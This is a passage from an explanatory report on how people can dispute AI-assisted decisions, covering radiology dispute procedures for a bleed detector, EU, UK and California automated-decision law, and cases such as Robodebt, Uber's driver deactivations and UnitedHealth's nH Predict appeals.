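6. **Feedback.** Each month the supplier receives every dispute, including those the detector won. The contract obliges it to reply within 30 days and to announce updates in advance.
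7. **Suspension.** The senior radiologist on duty can switch the detector off for the rest of the shift. The head of department and someone from outside it decide within two working days whether it stays off.

Starting disputes automatically protects people who disagree, because nobody has to decide to raise one. The department should also analyse disputes by type of scan, and appraisals should not count how many each person opens or loses. A trainee whose superior accepts the detector's answer can open a challenge without the superior's permission. The record would show that a colleague had looked at the scan independently, which may reduce the risk of blame for disagreeing with the AI.

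The Stockholm comparison gives an idea of the third reader's workload. The best detector flagged 198 of the 3,902 scans, of which 159 showed a bleed and 39 did not. If the on-call radiologist had raised no false alarms and never changed their mind after seeing the detector's result, the two would have disagreed on 66 scans: 17 bleeds that only the detector found, 10 that only the radiologist found, and 39 false flags. At 10 minutes per scan, the third reader would need 11 hours to review these, compared with 650 hours to reread every scan.

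Always following the detector would find 17 of the 27 disputed bleeds, so a third reader has to find at least 18 to reduce the number missed. If the third reader found 22 and cleared 31 of the 39 false flags, the department would have 12 missed bleeds and 8 false alarms, compared with 17 and 39 if it always followed the detector. The first two readers both missed seven of those 12 bleeds, so a procedure that starts with a disagreement cannot catch them.

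### Urgent scans

The default is hardest to apply to a patient with stroke symptoms. If only the detector flags a bleed, the chance that the bleed is real is 17 in 56, or about 30%, based on the Stockholm figures. That is surely high enough to justify delaying a clot-dissolving drug for 10 minutes. But most such patients would have no bleed, and withholding the drug altogether could leave them disabled.

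For these patients, the default should therefore apply only during the 10-minute wait. After that, the treating doctor decides, knowing both readings and how often each kind of flag has proved right. A small hospital may have no third reader available at night, so it needs an agreement with a remote radiologist before it adopts the procedure. Otherwise the default will settle most night-time disputes.

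### A third reader who always sides with the AI

If the third reader sides with the detector every time, the procedure takes more work but gives the same result as following the detector. Hiding which marks came from the detector makes this kind of deference harder, but experienced radiologists may still recognise its patterns, even when its marks are displayed in the same way as those of human readers.

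Comparing the third reader's two recorded decisions, made before and after learning the source of each opinion, helps to explain why they side with the detector. Suppose they side with it in 25 of 50 disputes before learning the source and in 48 afterwards. Knowing the source is evidently changing their decisions, and the department could stop revealing it to them. If they side with the detector in 48 cases from the start, they may share its habits or recognise its marks. The department can check whether that is a problem by looking at outcomes or by deliberately inserting a few errors.

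The department should count third readers' missed bleeds and false alarms separately, rather than judge them by the share of disputes they get right. On the Stockholm figures, a third reader who always backed the radiologist would be right in 49 of 66 disputes but would miss 17 bleeds. One who always backed the detector would miss only 10 bleeds, despite being right in just 17 disputes.

### A tool more accurate than every reader

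Arbitration can also make decisions worse. Return to yes-or-no questions on which both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and suppose that the AI is right with probability *p*, the first reader with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right in a share of cases equal to

*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *p*)].

A third reader improves on the AI only if they settle a larger share of disputes correctly than the AI does. In the earlier 90/80 example, the AI is right in 69% of disputes. A third reader who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are also independent, raises final accuracy to about 93%, despite being less accurate than the AI overall.

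If the AI is right 98% of the time, the share of disagreements in which it is right rises to 92%, and letting the same third reader settle them lowers accuracy from 98% to about 95%. Even when both people disagree with the AI, it is right three times out of four. If the two people tend to make the same errors, the AI is even more likely to be right.

Once a department learns from its own records that it has reached this point, it should let the AI's reading stand in ordinary disputes and reserve the third reader's vote for cases where the AI lacked evidence or was outside its tested range. It should check outcomes to see whether those exceptions are justified. Because missing a bleed is much worse than a false alarm, two radiologists who both see blood should still be able to overrule the AI's "no". The department should also keep sending a random sample of the other disputes to a third reader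 to find out whether the AI has deteriorated.

The number of disputes is an earlier warning sign. At the Stockholm rate, a hospital that scans 300 heads a week would expect about five disputes, and chance alone would produce 12 or more in a week only about once in three years. If the count reaches 12, the senior radiologist should reread the disputed scans that day, since the cause could be a faulty update or a new trainee. Suspending the detector also carries a risk, since on the Stockholm figures a week without it could mean one more missed bleed at this hospital.

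## Challenges by the people a decision affects

Often only the person affected by a decision can supply facts that neither the AI nor the reviewer saw. If a radiologist and an AI detector both miss a brain bleed, the imaging department has no disagreement to settle, but the patient might still object because he knows his headache is getting worse. A benefit claimant knows which months she worked, and a student knows that his essay had a second page that the scanner missed.

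People rarely challenge mistakes in their favour. A student who gets a 5 for an essay that deserves a 2 has little reason to complain. Challenges by the people affected therefore mostly correct errors that hurt them, and someone inside the institution still has to look for errors that help them.

### What makes a right to contest usable

Suppose a council's software stops a woman's housing benefit because a payroll record shows income that she didn't declare. The record belongs to someone else with the same name. To get her benefit back, she needs several things:

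- Notice that software played a part. Otherwise she may assume that an official studied her file and knows something she doesn't.
- Reasons she can answer. "Your income was too high" gives her nothing to check, but "a payroll record shows £1,900 from a bakery in March" lets her reply that she has never worked in a bakery.
- Someone with the power to change the result, who looks at the payroll record itself and doesn't just confirm that the software followed its rules.
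- A time limit for the answer. If she could lose her home in the meantime, the council should also keep paying until it replies.
- No duty to prove that the software is faulty. She can say what is wrong in her own case, but only the council can find out how its software matched the names. The subpostmasters in the Horizon cases faced that burden without access to the error logs.

The council can still win, but it has to answer her objection itself. A good answer would be that the payroll record carries her national insurance number and bank account.

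### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that the contract and consent exceptions explicitly require a chance to contest the decision with a human being. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

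The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to question, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank would not have known how the agency reached the score.

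National courts have to judge how strong "strongly" is, and a high acceptance rate won't settle that on its own.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the person's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy.

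An explanation of this kind can still fail to reveal the mistake. If the company tells the woman with the wrong payroll record that she would have passed with £300 less income, the statement is true but doesn't show whose income the company used. She also needs to see the data, which she has a separate right to request under the GDPR.

### Oversight and explanation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a person takes part. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The law also names automation bias and requires providers to enable those people to "remain aware" of it.

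Awareness is a modest goal, since the students in Skitka's simulator knew that the automated aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't stop a hospital or council from giving each official 200 cases a day.

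Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them. The list includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits.

Neither article applies to such systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

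The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the right that individuals can use directly. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right still applies when a human nominally makes it. But the article gives no right to a new decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanations must at least enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

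Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are postponed, and the exemption for older systems refers to the whole Act. A company that refuses an explanation today therefore has two plausible arguments, and until a court rules on them, nobody can be sure that the right to an explanation works in practice. Article 86 also wouldn't help the man with the head scan, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III and a bleed detector is a medical device.

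### The rules in the UK and California

On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. A company can now rely on its legitimate interests to make significant automated decisions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The company must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

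These duties apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, use the same phrase. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interpreted the general rules in a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A statutory code that courts must take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

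In the US, regulations under California's consumer privacy law provide a right of appeal. A business that uses automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must generally let people opt out. For many decisions, it can instead offer an appeal to a person who has the authority to overturn the result and considers the information the consumer sends in. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

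| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated ones, including scores that others draw strongly on | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on a listed system's output, even if a person decided | An explanation | In force on paper, with uncertain reach |
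| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Those without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force |
| California regulations | Those made without real human involvement | An opt-out or an appeal to a person | Deadline of 1 January 2027 |

### When the human decision-maker is only nominal

Three of these four rules stop applying once a person is genuinely involved, so organisations have a reason to add someone who only clicks "approve". Regulators therefore look at what that person can do. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, UK employers need active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. California's regulations also require the person to know how to interpret the output and to analyse it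 along with other relevant information.

Many employers seem to rely solely on automated recruitment tools, without effective human oversight. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the regulator often found this in its contact with more than 30 employers.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber staff's involvement in several driver dismissals had been little more than symbolic. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over a wider set of cases from 2018 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's systems suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. It says it never automated permanent deactivations,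 according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*.

Records could settle a dispute like this. If staff never opened the driver's file, or had no way to reverse the software's recommendation, their involvement was a formality. Review times and reversal rates are weaker evidence, for the same reasons as in any team that reviews AI outputs.

Even when human review is genuine, people may have no right to contest a decision. The reviewers in the earlier worked example could reject outputs and sometimes did, so their involvement would probably count as meaningful. Someone harmed by one of the 12 errors they accepted may therefore have no right to contest under Article 22 or its UK replacement. Of the four rules, only Article 86 would clearly cover such a case, and it provides only a right to an explanation. A better rule would let people contest any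 decision that an AI output materially influenced, regardless of who signed it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple arithmetic, with no AI, but it is the best-documented example of what happens when people have to disprove an automated result. From 2015 the government used it to look for welfare recipients who had been overpaid because they had under-reported their earnings. It worked roughly as follows:

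1. Software compared a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, with the earnings they had reported each fortnight while on benefits.
2. If the totals didn't match, the department asked the person to explain, often with payslips that were several years old.
3. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the average.
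4. The department demanded repayment, sometimes with a 10% penalty, and could use debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

Averaging only works for people with steady earnings. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the tax record doesn't show when he stopped working, the software attributes A$1,000 of undeclared income to each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing. Although he reported his income correctly, he then has to prove it.

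Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated such mismatches and could ask the employer for records. The scheme moved that work to people who had less access to the evidence. Someone whose former employer had closed might have been right but unable to prove it.

Some people challenged their debts and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged income could not prove a debt, and he reached the same conclusion in later cases. An appeal would have led to a more public ruling, but the department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. So the winners had their debts set aside while the department went on sending the same letters to others. It didn't stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient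 who had lost her tax refund to a debt she didn't owe.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

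### Denials of Medicare Advantage care

A similar dispute in the US concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover for older and disabled people. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the software's predictions to override doctors and cut off care too early. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides planning and that clinicians make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules. The news outlet STAT reported that managers had pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, which, if true, would have left those staff little discretion.

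In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He also excused the patients from first exhausting Medicare's appeals process. He allowed the families to gather evidence but did not decide whether the software had replaced physicians' judgement.

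In that appeals process, a patient first asks the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds its denial, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. Further appeals can go to a judge, an appeals council and finally a federal court. A patient whose nursing-home cover is about to end can appeal faster to an outside review body, but typically has only about two days' notice in which to do so.

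Official figures show that few patients appeal, but most appeals succeed. The health department's inspector general reported in 2018 that patients and providers appealed about 1% of denials between 2014 and 2016, and that insurers reversed 75% of those at the first level of appeal. KFF, a research organisation, analyses more recent data that insurers report to the Medicare agency on requests for approval before treatment. Insurers denied 4.1 million of these requests in 2024. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. Both sets of figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part.

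### What a high reversal rate leaves out

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 100 people appeal and 80 of them win. The 80% success rate covers only the denials that were appealed. Nobody has looked at the other 900, so the rate doesn't establish how often the insurer is wrong or whether the appeals process works well. The table covers three possibilities, assuming that every successful appeal corrects a real error and every unsuccessful one was rightly refused.

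| Share of all denials that were wrong | Wrong denials | Corrected on appeal | Left standing | Share of errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 80 | 720 | 90% |
| 30% | 300 | 80 | 220 | 73% |
| 13% | 130 | 80 | 50 | 38% |

Suppose people appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *v* of those appeals. If a share *d* of all denials is wrong, appeals correct *av*/*d* of the errors. Here *av* is 8%, so if more than 16% of denials were wrong, appeals left most of the errors uncorrected.

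The 13% in the last row is the share of denied requests that the inspector general found had met Medicare's coverage rules, in a 2022 report on a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019. That is far below the reversal rates of 75% to 81% on appeal. One reason is probably that people appeal when their case is strong and they have a doctor willing to help. Another is that a doctor may send in missing records with the appeal, in which case both the insurer's denial and its later reversal were arguably correct.

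If roughly 13% of denials were also wrong in other years, appeals corrected only about 6% of wrong denials when 1% of patients appealed. At the 2024 rates, they could have corrected up to about 71%. The reversal rate barely changed between the two periods, so nearly all of the improvement would come from more appeals. But if half of the 2024 denials were wrong, appeals corrected fewer than one in five of the wrong ones. Only checking denials that nobody appealed could show which figure is closer.

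The families suing UnitedHealth infer an error rate for all denials from the few that were appealed, which is the mistake the table is meant to prevent. They claim in their complaint that nH Predict has a 90% error rate because more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, successful appeals account for about 0.18% of denials and are weak evidence of how many of the rest were wrong. An insurer would make the opposite mistake by assuming that the 99.8% who didn't appeal were satisfied, because some of them will have been too ill to appeal or will have run out of time.

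### Reaching people who don't appeal

In the middle row of the table, 220 errors remain among the 900 people who didn't appeal. An insurer could review 100 of those cases at random, using a reviewer who reads the medical file before seeing the original decision. This would find only about 24 errors, but the insurer would also learn that between about 145 and 295 errors remained, which it can't learn from appeals. The sample should include some approvals too, because patients won't report mistakes in their favour.

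Advocates, such as a patient adviser, a legal aid lawyer or a student union representative, help people who wouldn't appeal alone. Suppose 80 of 100 appeals succeed without advocates. If advocates bring another 100 and half of those succeed, the process corrects 130 errors instead of 80, but the success rate falls from 80% to 65%. A manager who judged the advocates by the success rate would conclude that they were bringing weak cases, even though they had helped correct 50 more decisions. Advocates also cost money for every case, and they can help only people who know that something has gone wrong.

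A collective complaint can expose a pattern that no single case reveals. One suspended driver can't tell whether Uber's software made a mistake or whether the company suspends everyone that way. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection regulator. A fine followed six years later, but it doesn't itself compensate the drivers for lost income. The Robodebt class action did bring compensation, but only after years of unlawful debts. Collective complaints are therefore better at stopping a bad practice than at helping someone who needs a quick answer.

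Correcting all similar cases after one successful appeal can help most when errors have a common cause. If 120 of the 220 remaining errors arose because the software misread the same form, one appeal could lead the insurer to all 120. Similar errors are easier to find in software decisions than in human ones, because a program with a fixed fault tends to repeat it and leaves a searchable record. A language model's errors may vary more from case to case, but the insurer can still look for cases with the same missing document or wrongly applied rule.

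For this to work, whoever decides an appeal has to record why the original decision was wrong, and the organisation has to keep the software version and inputs for each case. Someone outside the team that made the decisions should then decide whether the fault could have affected other people. Before changing 120 decisions at once, that person should check perhaps 20 by hand, because a hasty bulk correction can introduce new errors. The organisation also has a reason to avoid the search, because paying one claimant is cheaper than reopening thousands of files. A law or contract could therefore give it, for example, 30 days to look for similar cases and tell the people affected. Such a rule would have forced Australia's department to confront the problem with averaging in the spring of 2017, more than two and a half years before it stopped the practice.
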